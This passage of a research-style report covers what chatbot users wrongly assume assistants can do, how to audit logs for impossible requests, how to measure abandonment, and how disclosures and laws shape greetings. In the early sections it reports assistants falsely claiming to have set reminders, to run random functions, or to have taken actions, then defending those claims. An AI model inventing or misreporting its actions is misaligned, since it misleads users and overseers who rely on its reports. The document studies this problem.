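The web-access cases are more convincing and show how a user can run into a failure without discovering its cause. One person asked for a program to read a weather dataset at a link. The model could not open the link, so it wrote the program with guessed column names, and the program crashed. When the user pasted in the error, the reply included advice to check that the data contained those columns, but no mention that the names were guesses.

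### How the assistant replied

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of reply to such requests, including outright refusal. Sometimes the model qualified its answer, for example by giving its knowledge cutoff date before suggesting code for the "latest" version of a library. Sometimes it did a different task, such as writing a Python program for a user who had asked for a number. It also sometimes attempted the task without mentioning any limitation, and its answer could well be right.

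The remaining kind is fabricated compliance. One user asked for a reminder to phone somebody in two days. The model replied that it had set one for 2 p.m. and would remind the user then, but it had no calendar and no way to contact anyone. The user did not complain, so an audit that looks for frustrated messages would miss this conversation.

To estimate how often the model refused, the researchers searched its replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access". They found such phrases in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The search missed refusals worded differently, but it still suggests that most users with a mistaken assumption never received a plain correction.

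Refusals were much more common for images and other non-text output (62.9%) than for web access (25.3%). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can easily generate a false claim to have read a page but can't generate a fake picture in plain text. Their counting rules also contributed. A request for a graph did not count as impossible if the user was content with code that would draw one, so the remaining cases include a higher share of refusals. But the same rule applied to calculations and to running code, where the refusal rates were only 25.9% and 35.7%, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain why images stand out.

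Users who asked the assistant about its abilities did not always get a true answer. The assistant told one user who wanted to compare two files to send them as attachments, but when the user asked how, it said it could not receive files. In a game resembling chess, it claimed to call a random function to choose its moves. Only after the user questioned this over several turns did it say that the numbers were hypothetical examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite an analysis of Google Bard logs that also found replies describing abilities Bard did not have. Asking about an ability therefore helps users only if the answer comes from a source more reliable than the assistant's own account.

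### Whether visible failures correct beliefs

WildChat records a scrambled version of each user's IP address, which researchers can use as an imperfect stand-in for a person. O'Brien and colleagues counted how many addresses were linked to the same kind of impossible request in more than one conversation.

| Request | Conversations with a refusal | Addresses that repeated the request |
|---|---|---|
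| Images and other non-text output | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |
| Running code | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Calculations | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Web access | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |

One explanation is that people learn from failures they can see. Someone who asks for a picture and gets an apology stops asking, but someone who pastes in a link and gets a plausible summary has no reason to stop. The alternative is that disappointed users left. Someone who gave up on the assistant after failing to get a picture would not repeat the request either, so the log would look the same. The researchers raise both possibilities and say their data cannot distinguish between them.

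Some of the evidence counts against the simplest form of the alternative. The people who asked for images were the least active users, so they had fewer chances to repeat themselves. But the differences between types of request remained after the researchers controlled for the number of conversations from each address (p = 0.001). This adjustment helps only with people who came back. Someone who left after a single refusal has only one conversation in the log, so we can't tell what they would have asked for next.

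Chance probably doesn't explain the absence of repeats. With none in 62 addresses, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, but that is well below the 18% for web access.

A more serious problem is that the sample included only conversations containing Python code. If a user asked for a drawing of a horse and got a refusal with no code, the study missed that request, along with any second attempt in another chat without code. The finding is only that nobody asked for an image twice in conversations that also involved Python. Programmers who want the assistant to read documentation are likely to want it again the next day, in another conversation full of code. That alone could make requests for web access look more persistent than requests for images.

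Repetition may also come from habit. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations and found that people settled into their own phrasing for requests within a few sessions. Wording a person used early on was 5 to 50 times more likely to reappear later. Someone who pastes in a link every time may have stopped thinking about whether the assistant opens it, since pasting takes little effort and the link might help.

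Larger changes in behaviour seem to come more from changes in who is using the product than from what individuals learn. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Frequent users wrote more complex messages and appeared to complete more of their tasks than occasional users, but most of that difference was there from their first days, and individuals changed little over time. When overall behaviour shifted, this was largely because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users.

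This should make an operator cautious about interpreting logs in which experienced users make fewer impossible requests than new ones. The experienced users may have learned, or people with mistaken expectations may have left before becoming experienced. However, Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad habits, such as task type and sentence length. A narrow belief, such as whether the chatbot can draw, might still change after one clear refusal.

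The idea that visible failures correct users' beliefs is plausible, but these logs give it only modest support. A better test would compare users who made the same impossible request and got either a refusal or fabricated compliance, measuring how many in each group came back and how many of those repeated the request. If users learn from refusals, those who return after one should repeat the request less often than those who return after fabricated compliance. If refusals drive users away, a smaller share of the refused group should return.

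### What the old logs can tell us about today's assistants

The WildChat conversations in this study are from 2023 and 2024. Many assistants can now search the web, run code, make images and remember earlier chats, so asking one of them to read a link or draw a graph is an ordinary request. O'Brien and colleagues accept that several of their categories would no longer count as misconceptions for an assistant with those functions. Their figures should not be used to estimate what users get wrong now.

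WildChat's users were also unusual. Its creators believe that most of them had some connection to the IT industry, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled the most active Copilot users more than the occasional ones. People who seldom use chatbots may have quite different misunderstandings, and disclosure most needs to reach them.

None of these logs runs into 2026, so the evidence on current assistants is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which users of an AI agent for finding information commonly thought that it followed fixed rules or looked things up in a database. They also expected all its answers to come from a search, when some came from the model's training. In *WaLLM*, about 9% of the assistant's replies were unacceptable. These replies concerned subjects such as current news, online content, local matters and the assistant's own design, which users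 had evidently assumed it could help with.

Fabricated compliance continued after GPT-4. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2025 report which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often made up actions it claimed to have taken, then defended those claims when users questioned them.

As assistants gain functions, users' mistakes probably shift from what AI can do to what a particular product can do. A traveller whose personal assistant books hotels and sends emails has good reason to think that an airline's chatbot can pay a refund, but will be wrong if the airline has not connected it to the payment system. O'Brien and colleagues see a similar problem with assistants that employers provide, whose users may not know which internal documents the assistant can reach. Users of agents may also not know whether an action the assistant reports has taken place. These are inferences, which an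 operator can check by reading its own recent logs.

### Auditing a chatbot's logs

An audit should begin with a list of what the chatbot could do on each date the logs cover, including any differences between types of account. If an airline's chatbot became able to change seats in March, a request for a seat change was impossible in February but not in April. Without this list, the people reading the logs will rely on their own beliefs about the chatbot, which may be as mistaken as the users'.

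The next step is to choose categories. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, sorted the requests in 1,193 public conversations and included a category for questions about the system itself, such as whether it can access the internet. That category is a reasonable starting point for ability questions. Impossible requests need a category for each missing function that users seem to expect. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen conversations will show what these functions are and roughly how often users request them.

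Every category needs a definition, a clear example and some near misses. For the airline, the rules might look like this:

| Message | How to count it |
|---|---|
| "What can you do?", at the start | General ability check, before any task |
| "So what can you do?", after a failed request | General ability check, after a failure |
| "Can you change flights?", with the booking number only after a yes | Specific ability check |
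| "Can you change my flight to Tuesday?", with the booking number | Ordinary request, politely worded |
| "Refund me" | Impossible request |
| "How do I get a refund?" | Neither, because the user wants instructions |

Researchers will have to drop some categories. O'Brien and colleagues began with eleven and dropped three, including one for programmers who seemed to expect the assistant to test their code. Many had asked whether a program "works", and the annotators could not agree on whether they wanted the assistant to run it or just read it through.

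Relevant conversations are too rare in a large log for people to find by reading everything. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model check each of the 11,429 conversations against each of the eight categories, which took 91,432 calls. They told this model to flag anything doubtful, then used stricter models to narrow the results. Running the strongest model on everything would have cost about $2,000, so they used a free model on their university's computers for the first pass and paid roughly $40 for each of the two later passes.

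The researchers chose the screening model by testing several on 12 conversations they already knew were relevant. The one they picked found all 12 in each of ten runs. Two others also found all 12, but one of these flagged 82 of the 96 possible combinations of conversation and category, so using it would have saved very little reading. The chosen model may still have missed relevant conversations elsewhere, because 12 is a small sample and the researchers had used the same conversations to improve their instructions.

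People then have to check the results, starting with several who label the same conversations independently. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction for chance matters because most conversations don't belong in any given category, so two people who always answered "no" would always agree. In O'Brien and colleagues' test on 30 conversations, pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 94% to 95% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.70 to 0.75. Kappa for the whole group had been 0.62 before the annotators discussed their disagreements and tightened a rule. If agreement is poor, the definitions need more work before anyone counts the conversations in each category.

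At least one person should then read every conversation the models flagged. A second reader is useful, but should not see the first reader's labels. O'Brien and colleagues let their reviewers see them and got kappas above 0.9, which they rightly present as a check on the labels rather than as independent agreement.

For each case, the reader should also record what kind of reply the chatbot gave and what the user did next. If the chatbot can take actions, this means comparing its replies with the records of the system it acts on, because a transcript alone can't reveal a well-written fabrication. For example, if the chatbot told a traveller that a flight had changed, the reader can check the booking system to see whether that is true.

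Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest caution in using a language model to judge whether each user got what they wanted. Two people who labelled whether tasks were complete agreed on only 62% of a sample (κ = 0.25), and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them even less. In WildChat, many of the conversations that the model marked as incomplete contained no real task, only a message such as "Hi".

The results should include the number of users as well as the number of messages and conversations, since IBM's 1.8% and 22.0% refer to the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed near-identical conversations from the same address, and almost all the impossible requests lost this way were repeated attempts at web access. An operator who wants to know whether people keep making the same mistake should count the repeats before deleting them.

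The final counts will be too low, because the screening will have missed some cases. O'Brien and colleagues' 450 conversations are 3.9% of the ones they screened. Two of the researchers had earlier read a random sample of 500 conversations themselves and found 50 cases, or 10%. That count used all eleven categories, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but cases that the models missed probably account for part of the gap. The second round of screening alone discarded about half of the possible cases without anyone reading them.

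An operator can estimate the shortfall by reading some conversations that the models did not flag. Suppose the airline screens 10,000 conversations. The models flag 600, and readers confirm impossible requests in 300 of them. The readers then take a random sample of 400 from the other 9,400 and find 8 more, which is 2%. That suggests about 188 missed cases and a total of 488, although with such a small sample the total could be from about 400 to 670. If the estimate of 488 is right, reporting only the confirmed 300 would understate the number of conversations with impossible requests by more than a third.

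Even a perfect count of impossible requests would not measure mistaken beliefs accurately. Jokes, tests and pasted homework would inflate it, and it would miss users who held a false belief but had no occasion to act on it, as well as users who underestimated the chatbot and so never asked.

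## Measuring when frustrated users give up

An operator has to know which users gave up to test Google's and Microsoft's claim that unrealistic expectations lead to abandonment, and this is often unclear from the logs. A traveller who closes the airline's chat window may have lost patience or may have found out the baggage fee.

### What counts as giving up

The three kinds of abandonment need separate measures, and each is easy to confuse with something harmless.

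| What the user does | How to measure it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the conversation before reaching the goal | Check whether the task was completed in the chat, on the website or by phone | Getting the answer and closing the window |
| Stops using the product | Count the days since the last visit and compare them with how often people need the service | Having no trip to plan |
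| Keeps it only for trivial tasks | Compare the tasks each user attempts before and after a failure | Never having wanted anything more |

Abandonment is hard to measure mainly because satisfied users, like frustrated ones, rarely say goodbye to a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 travellers ask a chatbot about baggage fees. It gives 800 of them a correct answer and they leave, while the other 200 leave because they can't understand the reply. An operator who counts every conversation without a closing "thanks" as abandoned could report an abandonment rate near 100%, when the true rate is 20%. Fabricated compliance can cause the opposite error by making a failed conversation look successful.

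The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the chat, such as whether the booking changed or whether the traveller phoned about the same problem within a week. For questions that leave no such evidence, the chatbot can ask "Did you get what you came for?", although many users won't reply.

Academic work on "discontinuance" can blur these outcomes. *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026), a study of university students, uses the word for stopping, suspending, reducing or abandoning use, and also for intending to do so. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026) covers only intention. Intentions are easier to survey than actual quitting, but people who say they will quit may carry on, and others quit without planning to.

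### Breakdowns at a Taiwanese bank

In *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020) searched the logs of a bank's Facebook Messenger chatbot for points where users left the conversation. The chatbot gave general information about exchange rates, credit cards, mortgages and investments, but had no access to customers' accounts. It used IBM's Watson software to match each message to a likely intention. After cleaning, the logs from May to July 2017 contained 17,136 exchanges (each a user message and a reply) with 1,685 users.

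The researchers counted an absence of more than 10 days as abandonment, because 79.5% of returning users came back within 10 days. A longer threshold would have been more convincing but would have forced them to discard more of their three-month log. To check the threshold, they looked at users who had been away for more than 10 days before the end of June, and 94.5% of them did not return in the remaining month or so of data.

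Breakdowns occurred in 1,607 exchanges, or 9.4%. Nearly all followed typed messages, 25% of which failed, compared with 0.4% of button presses. Li and colleagues sorted the breakdowns into 12 types by what the user was doing and whether the chatbot misread the message or failed to recognise it.

| What the user was doing | Misread (% of breakdowns) | Not recognised (% of breakdowns) |
|---|---|---|
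| Sending the kind of message the chatbot expected | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| Adding an explanation to an earlier message | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Sending an unfinished message | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Finishing an unfinished message | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Staying on a topic the chatbot had moved on from | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Restarting the subject | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After 35% of breakdowns, users tried again on the same subject, most often by rephrasing (8.8%), adding words (6.7%) or repeating themselves (5.8%). After about 41%, they changed the subject, including 13.5% in which they didn't return to the old one for more than 10 days. After 6.7%, they left the conversation but returned within 10 days, and after 17.6%, they abandoned the chatbot. Li and colleagues count changing the subject as quitting, so their overall quitting rate is 65%, although users left the conversation after only about 24% of breakdowns.

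Users were more likely to leave when they had spread a thought over several messages, as people do when texting a friend, and the chatbot treated each message as complete. The five less common kinds of breakdown made up about 12% of the total but 18.7% of those that led to abandonment, which implies that users left after roughly 28% of them, compared with 16% of the rest. When the chatbot failed to recognise an added explanation or the second half of a message, users left more than half the time. These two results come from only about 40 and 18 breakdowns, so the exact rates could easily differ in another log.

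Li and colleagues found that 45% of users who abandoned the chatbot left after a single breakdown, and 75% after no more than two. They list three consecutive breakdowns as a warning sign that a user is about to leave, but an operator who waited for the third would be too late for most of these users. The chance of leaving was 14.9% at the first breakdown and 25.9% at a second in a row. It fell sharply after four, probably because only the most persistent users remained.

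Users' last messages are a more useful sign. Users generally changed the subject more often than they reworded a request, but just before abandoning the chatbot they were more likely to reword. Someone who asks for the same thing in two or three ways and then leaves is unlikely to be satisfied.

The study doesn't show how much the breakdowns added to the number of people leaving, because it doesn't report how many users left for good after an exchange that worked. Many users probably came with one question about a mortgage or a credit card and had no reason to return, since the average user had only 1.7 sessions. The 14.9% rate of leaving after a first breakdown would be a serious problem if the rate after a successful exchange were only 3%, but barely worse than normal if it were 12%.

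### Retreating to simple tasks

Counts of lost users leave out people who keep a product but no longer ask much of it. Between November 2014 and February 2015, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 self-described regular users of voice assistants for *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016). Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Cortana (two people used both Siri and Google Now).

Most participants formed their opinion of an assistant after it had failed at an important task two to six times. They then used it only for setting reminders or checking the weather. One participant, Sarah, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt before concluding, "no, you're always going to be rubbish". Another, Allan, tried several times to book cinema tickets, then gave up on that task but kept using Siri for things he knew it could do.

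Failure wasn't the only reason people kept to simple tasks. The task they most often avoided was making a phone call, because they feared ringing the wrong person. An operator who looked only for tasks that users dropped after a breakdown would miss people like Viv, who said she would never risk a call. Half the participants also said they did not know what their assistant could do, and some of them assumed it could do very little.

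Participants who knew less about technology began with higher expectations and tended to blame themselves when the assistant failed. They were also more likely to think it could not learn, so they experimented less. Those who knew more had lower expectations, were more forgiving and tried other commands until something worked. These results fit the idea that false expectations cause people to give up, but technical users also knew how to get better results, so they may have persisted because the assistant worked better for them.

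Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, found a similar mixture among nine early adopters of newer assistants. Seven had bought a Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device, or a Humane AI Pin, which is worn on clothing and projects text onto the wearer's palm. The others used subscription services for health questions or household calendars. Advertising had led buyers to expect the Rabbit to order food and taxis, and they were disappointed when it could not. One called it a "happy-meal toy" and looked forward to joining a class action against the company.

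Another participant returned his AI Pin, but his complaint was about usability. He and another owner found the projected display impractical in bright light. He kept his Rabbit despite believing its advertised technology did not exist, and used it to make images for a mental health campaign.

A nurse in the study used his Rabbit mainly to record notes, which he then gave to ChatGPT to summarise for medical records. He said this let him write up 12 patients in an hour. Counting only the functions he used would suggest he had retreated, even though he had found a use that saved him a lot of work. A measure of retreat should therefore record how much a task matters to the user as well as how many kinds of task they attempt.

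### Withdrawal after customer-service failures

Customers often can't choose whether to use a company's chatbot. For *When chatbots fail*, Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024) interviewed 23 people in Britain in early 2022 who had recently had a bad experience with a chatbot. The interviewees reported anger, frustration, a sense of betrayal when a chatbot had posed as a person, and what the researchers call passive defeat. One man described going through the same loop of options twice and accepting that nothing more would help.

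This kind of resignation is hard to find in logs because the customer sends no angry message. Some participants complained or tried to reach an employee, but others vented only to family and friends. Continued use can also be misleading. One woman said she often ended up with a chatbot because the company offered nothing else, so her repeat visits would have made an unpopular product look successful. Li and colleagues suggest that the bank's customers gave up so readily because they could turn to a website, an app or a branch.

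Some people who gave up on one company's chatbot also avoided other companies' chatbots. After a bad experience with a fashion brand's chatbot, one participant, Emily, began leaving other shops' websites as soon as she saw a chatbot. Those shops would have recorded a visitor who left without typing anything, and changing their chatbots' answers would not have kept her. Zhang and colleagues chose people who had had bad experiences, so their study can't show how common this reaction is.

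### Why people stop using today's assistants

There are few good figures on why people stop using language-model assistants, and the best recent survey covers people who never started. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, of whom 51% said they never used chatbots. Among these, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% privacy, 45% distrust of the accuracy and 29% not knowing how to use them. People who tried an assistant and stopped using it may have quite different reasons.

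TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (2026) describes a survey of 1,008 people by its parent company, Future. It reports that 14% used chatbots several times a day, down 31% in a year, while 30% did not use them at all, up 24%. If those are relative changes, heavy use fell from about 20% and non-use rose from about 24%. The reasons people gave for avoiding AI included privacy (32%), preferring human contact (31%) and not knowing what it could do (19%). The article compares two surveys rather than following the same people over time, so a different mix of respondents could account for the change. Pew, by contrast, found chatbot use rising among American adults.

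Some users leave for reasons unrelated to the assistant's abilities. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped by more than 295% in March 2026 after OpenAI made a deal with the US government, but it gives no starting number, so the scale is unclear. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes a campaign urging people to cancel their subscriptions for political and ethical reasons. Its organisers claimed tens of thousands of pledges. An operator who introduced a new disclosure in March 2026 and compared retention before and after would have learned very little about the disclosure's effect.

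People also move between assistants. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active users in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the products they used, 82.4% used at least two. Someone who stops appearing in one company's logs may be doing the same tasks with a competitor's assistant. False answers and content filtering were the most common frustrations, but the people who reported them still used the products.

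### Why surveys of remaining users mislead

A survey of current users leaves out the people the company disappointed most, because they have already left. Suppose 1,000 travellers try the airline's chatbot. The 300 who leave would rate it 2 out of 5, and the 700 who stay rate it 4. A survey of the remaining users gives an average of 4, but the average for everyone who tried it is 3.4.

Worse, the average can rise as people leave. Suppose 700 travellers still use the chatbot and rate it 4 on average. A new version then drives out another 200, who had rated it 3, while the other 500 go on rating it 4.4. The average rises from 4 to 4.4 even though nobody likes the chatbot any better.

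Even among current users, those who answer may not be typical. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) draws on a log of 461,689 customer-service chatbot sessions from a telecommunications company. Customers rated only 7.5% of the sessions, giving them an average of 2.16 out of 5. Customers with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, in which case the unrated sessions went better. Or the most frustrated customers may have closed the window before the rating question appeared.

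Awan and colleagues tried to check for this kind of bias and reported that 81.4% of people who finished their survey used AI daily, compared with 28.7% of those who dropped out partway. The real gap is probably much smaller, because the published totals suggest that the second figure counts people who never answered the question as not using AI daily. Of the roughly 42 dropouts who seem to have answered, 31 (about 74%) were daily users. Recruiting enthusiasts on technology forums is a much bigger source of bias.

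A company should draw its sample from everyone who started using the chatbot in a given month, including those who never came back, and contact them through another channel, such as email. It should also report how many people replied among those who came back and among those who didn't.

### False expectations or poor performance

Researchers can't tell from interviews and logs how often false expectations make users give up, because a failed request usually involves both a disappointed user and a chatbot that performed badly. Chhabra, Kaushal and Girija (2025), in *Determining the causes of user frustration in the case of conversational chatbots*, asked people about frustrating incidents and identified four causes: poor understanding, poor competence, too little customisation and too little humanity. But poor understanding, for example, might have annoyed users just as much if they had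 expected it.

In the bank's logs, poor performance seems to have caused much of the trouble. In 88% of breakdowns, the user had sent an expected kind of message, but the chatbot failed to interpret the wording. A customer who knew exactly what services the bank offered would have had the same problem. The researchers excluded messages outside the service's scope, such as small talk, which made up 5.5% of exchanges. Impossible requests are the clearest sign of a false expectation, but the study provides little evidence on whether users who make them give up.

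The less common breakdowns are better evidence that expectations play a role. People who split a message in two apparently assumed that the chatbot would connect the halves, as a friend would, and they left more often when it didn't. But they may also have left because the chatbot offered no way to correct the misunderstanding.

Usage logs can even make failures appear to keep people using a chatbot. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes one student who persisted through 141 turns of errors. It also reports a hazard ratio of 0.03 for replies in which ChatGPT stated its limitations. A hazard ratio compares how quickly two groups stop using something. Taken literally, this one means that students who received such replies stopped at 3% of the rate of otherwise similar students. Stating a chatbot's limits is unlikely to have so large an effect. A fairer analysis would take students who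 had all used ChatGPT for, say, four weeks and compare those who met a failure in the fourth week with those who did not.

An experiment can separate the two causes by changing one and holding the other constant. Crolic and colleagues did this with simulated customer-service chats, after asking participants to imagine an infuriating attempt to buy a camera. In one experiment, participants rated the company 5.36 out of 7 when the chatbot solved the customer's problem and 4.68 when it gave an ambiguous answer.

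In another experiment, the chatbot performed identically for everyone, but half the participants first read a warning not to expect too much. When the chatbot had a human name and face, the average rating of the company was 3.90 without the warning and 4.32 with it. When the chatbot was plainly automated, the averages were 4.63 and 4.25. Crolic and colleagues conclude that lowering expectations removes the penalty for seeming human. The warning did close the gap between the two versions, but partly because the company with the automated chatbot scored lower, and across both versions the warning had no significant effect. Lowering expectations may therefore help when they are inflated but do harm when they are reasonable. However, participants rated a fictional company and did not have to decide whether to keep using a real chatbot.

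A better design would vary expectations and performance together and measure who leaves. Suppose the airline recruited paid volunteers who had never used its chatbot, gave them all the same task, and obtained these abandonment rates:

| | Chatbot completes the task | Chatbot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers told that it often fails at this task | 10% | 40% |
| Volunteers told nothing | 10% | 55% |

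The chatbot's failure would raise abandonment by 30 percentage points even among people who had been warned, and not warning them would add another 15. The airline would then know that improving the chatbot would reduce abandonment more than describing it better would, though both would help. The airline could confirm that the warning had changed the volunteers' expectations by asking them to predict the chatbot's chance of success before they start.

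No published study in this area provides such a table using data on users who actually left. Poor performance probably causes most abandonment, and false expectations probably make some users less tolerant of poor performance, but the existing evidence isn't enough to estimate the share due to each.

### A field trial of a disclosure

For a company that only wants to know whether a disclosure reduces abandonment, a simpler trial is enough. Suppose 30% of first-time users abandon the airline's chatbot, and the airline hopes that stating what it can and cannot do will reduce this to 25%. It randomly assigns each new traveller to see either the current greeting or the new one. The number of travellers it needs in each group is approximately

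n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two abandonment rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits the risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.25, this gives

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

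travellers in each group, or 2,500 altogether. Small effects require far larger trials. To detect a fall from 30% to 28%, the airline would need about 8,080 in each group. If it can't determine the outcome for 10% of travellers, it should enrol about 1,390 in each group to end up with 1,250, and check that the missing travellers are equally common in both.

The airline should randomise people rather than conversations, so that a returning traveller sees the same greeting each time. Counting ten conversations with one person as ten independent results would make the trial look more precise than it is.

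A comparison of the two greetings also has to count everyone who saw them, including those who typed nothing. Suppose 375 of the 1,250 travellers who see the old greeting try the chatbot and give up. Of the 1,250 who see the new greeting, 100 read that the chatbot can't pay refunds and leave at once, and 275 of the other 1,150 give up later. Counting only people who typed something makes abandonment appear to fall from 30% to 24%, even though 375 travellers in each group left without getting what they wanted from the chatbot.

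Whether the new greeting helped depends on what happened to those 100 people. If they went straight to the refund form and got their money, the greeting saved them a pointless conversation. The main outcome should therefore be whether a traveller still had an unmet request after, say, seven days, whichever channel they used. The airline can measure this by checking its booking and phone records and surveying a random sample from both groups. It should set this definition before the trial begins so that it can't later choose one that favours the new greeting.

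Seven days is too short to tell whether travellers have abandoned the chatbot, since many people fly only once or twice a year. The airline can wait until each traveller next needs help and record whether they open the chatbot or go straight to the phone. It can also compare what returning users ask for with what they tried the first time. A traveller who once tried to move a flight and now asks only about baggage fees may have given up on using the chatbot for harder requests, although some will simply have a different question.

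## Writing the opening message

A chatbot's opening message appears to every user, although not everyone reads it. The designer has only a few lines and must decide whether to identify the chatbot as an AI, how to describe its role, which tasks to mention, whether to admit weaknesses and whether to offer contact with a human. Researchers have mostly studied these choices one at a time, by measuring trust, purchases or intentions. They have rarely checked whether users gained a more accurate idea of what the chatbot could do.

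### Saying that it is an AI

Companies worry that telling customers they are talking to a chatbot will put them off, and one large field experiment suggests that it can. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they learned this before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%, to about a fifth of the undisclosed rate.

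The customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was following the same highly structured script. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times Compared to Some Human*, a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, the company sold financial services, and some customers learned they had talked to a chatbot only after the conversation or after buying something. Telling customers later reduced the loss of sales.

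This result is weak evidence of how a traveller who opens an airline's chat window would respond to disclosure. The company phoned these customers, who had not asked for help. Some of those who bought from the undisclosed chatbot presumably did so because they thought they were talking to a person, so the fall in sales partly reflects what the company had gained by not telling them. Disclosure also reduced sales less among customers with more experience of AI, which far more people have now than in 2019. The finding that chatbots match proficient workers may not extend to other kinds of call either. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found AI callers substantially less effective than humans at getting borrowers to repay late loans, though they did not test disclosure.

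In two experiments in which people responded to imagined situations, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt found that disclosing a chatbot's identity could improve customer retention, depending on the kind of service. Their follow-up, *Resolving the Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma* (2021), is more useful for writing a greeting. It found that identity disclosure alone reduced trust, but that adding information about either the chatbot's expertise or its weaknesses could offset the loss.

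Since both kinds of information helped, a company can choose whichever is true and useful, and does not have to boast to make up for admitting that its chatbot is a machine. But higher trust is not always better. An airline could probably regain some trust by claiming expertise its chatbot lacks, and travellers would then rely on the chatbot when they shouldn't.

Naming the technology seems to add little. De Kock's master's thesis, *The Impact of GenAI-Disclosure on the Evaluation of Chatbot Conversations* (2025), compared a customer-service chatbot introduced as "based on ChatGPT" with one introduced only as a chatbot. Participants rated their trust before the introduction, after reading it and after the conversation. The two introductions produced no significant difference in trust, perceived expertise or the sense that the chatbot had violated expectations. Trust rose after the introduction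 and rose again if the conversation went well, but fell if the chatbot misunderstood the question. A single null result can't rule out a small effect, but a traveller learns nothing about refunds from "based on ChatGPT", so there is little reason to include it.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, most companies must now disclose that their chatbots are AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to a summary by Mondaq, a legal news site, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers are, roughly, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name.

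The rule exempts cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. However, the standards organisation BSI notes that the Commission wants "obvious" to be read narrowly, so an airline would be unwise to assume that its chat window is exempt. The information must also be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and must reach people "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. This rules out the late disclosure that protected sales in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Another law firm, CMS, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

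Article 50 does not require companies to tell users what a chatbot can do. Its other duties concern AI-generated content, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric data. An airline could comply with one sentence telling travellers that they are chatting with an AI, without mentioning that the chatbot can't pay refunds.

American states differ on when a chatbot must be disclosed. California's 2018 bot law bans using an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but a company that discloses the bot is not liable. Maine's 2025 law requires a clear notice if a chatbot used in trade might otherwise lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to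 disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots and exempts bots used only for customer service. It requires a notice wherever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and a statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

That statement about minors goes slightly beyond identity, but none of these provisions, as enacted, requires a company to list what its chatbot can and cannot do. Disclosing capabilities is therefore mostly voluntary, although a company that makes false claims about its chatbot may still break general rules against misleading customers. States often revise their chatbot disclosure laws, so an operator should check the current text.

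### Describing its role

A role such as "travel expert" or "trainee" gives users a quick idea of what to expect. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how such descriptions affect people before and after they use a chatbot. They collected 50 ratings for each of several descriptions and chose four: a "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm), a "shrewd travel executive" (competent but cold), a "toddler" (warm but not competent) and an "inexperienced teenager" (neither).

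In the first study, 140 participants either read that the bot was modelled on one of these characters or read no description. They rated how usable they expected it to be, then used it to choose flights and a hotel for a holiday. One of five customer-support workers wrote the chatbot's replies, using a database of flights and hotels, without knowing which description the participant had read. This setup kept the chatbot's performance at a human level and roughly equal across the groups. In a separate study, 80 people read one of the four descriptions and rated how likely they would be to try such a system, without using it.

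| Average rating out of 5 | Low-competence descriptions | High-competence descriptions |
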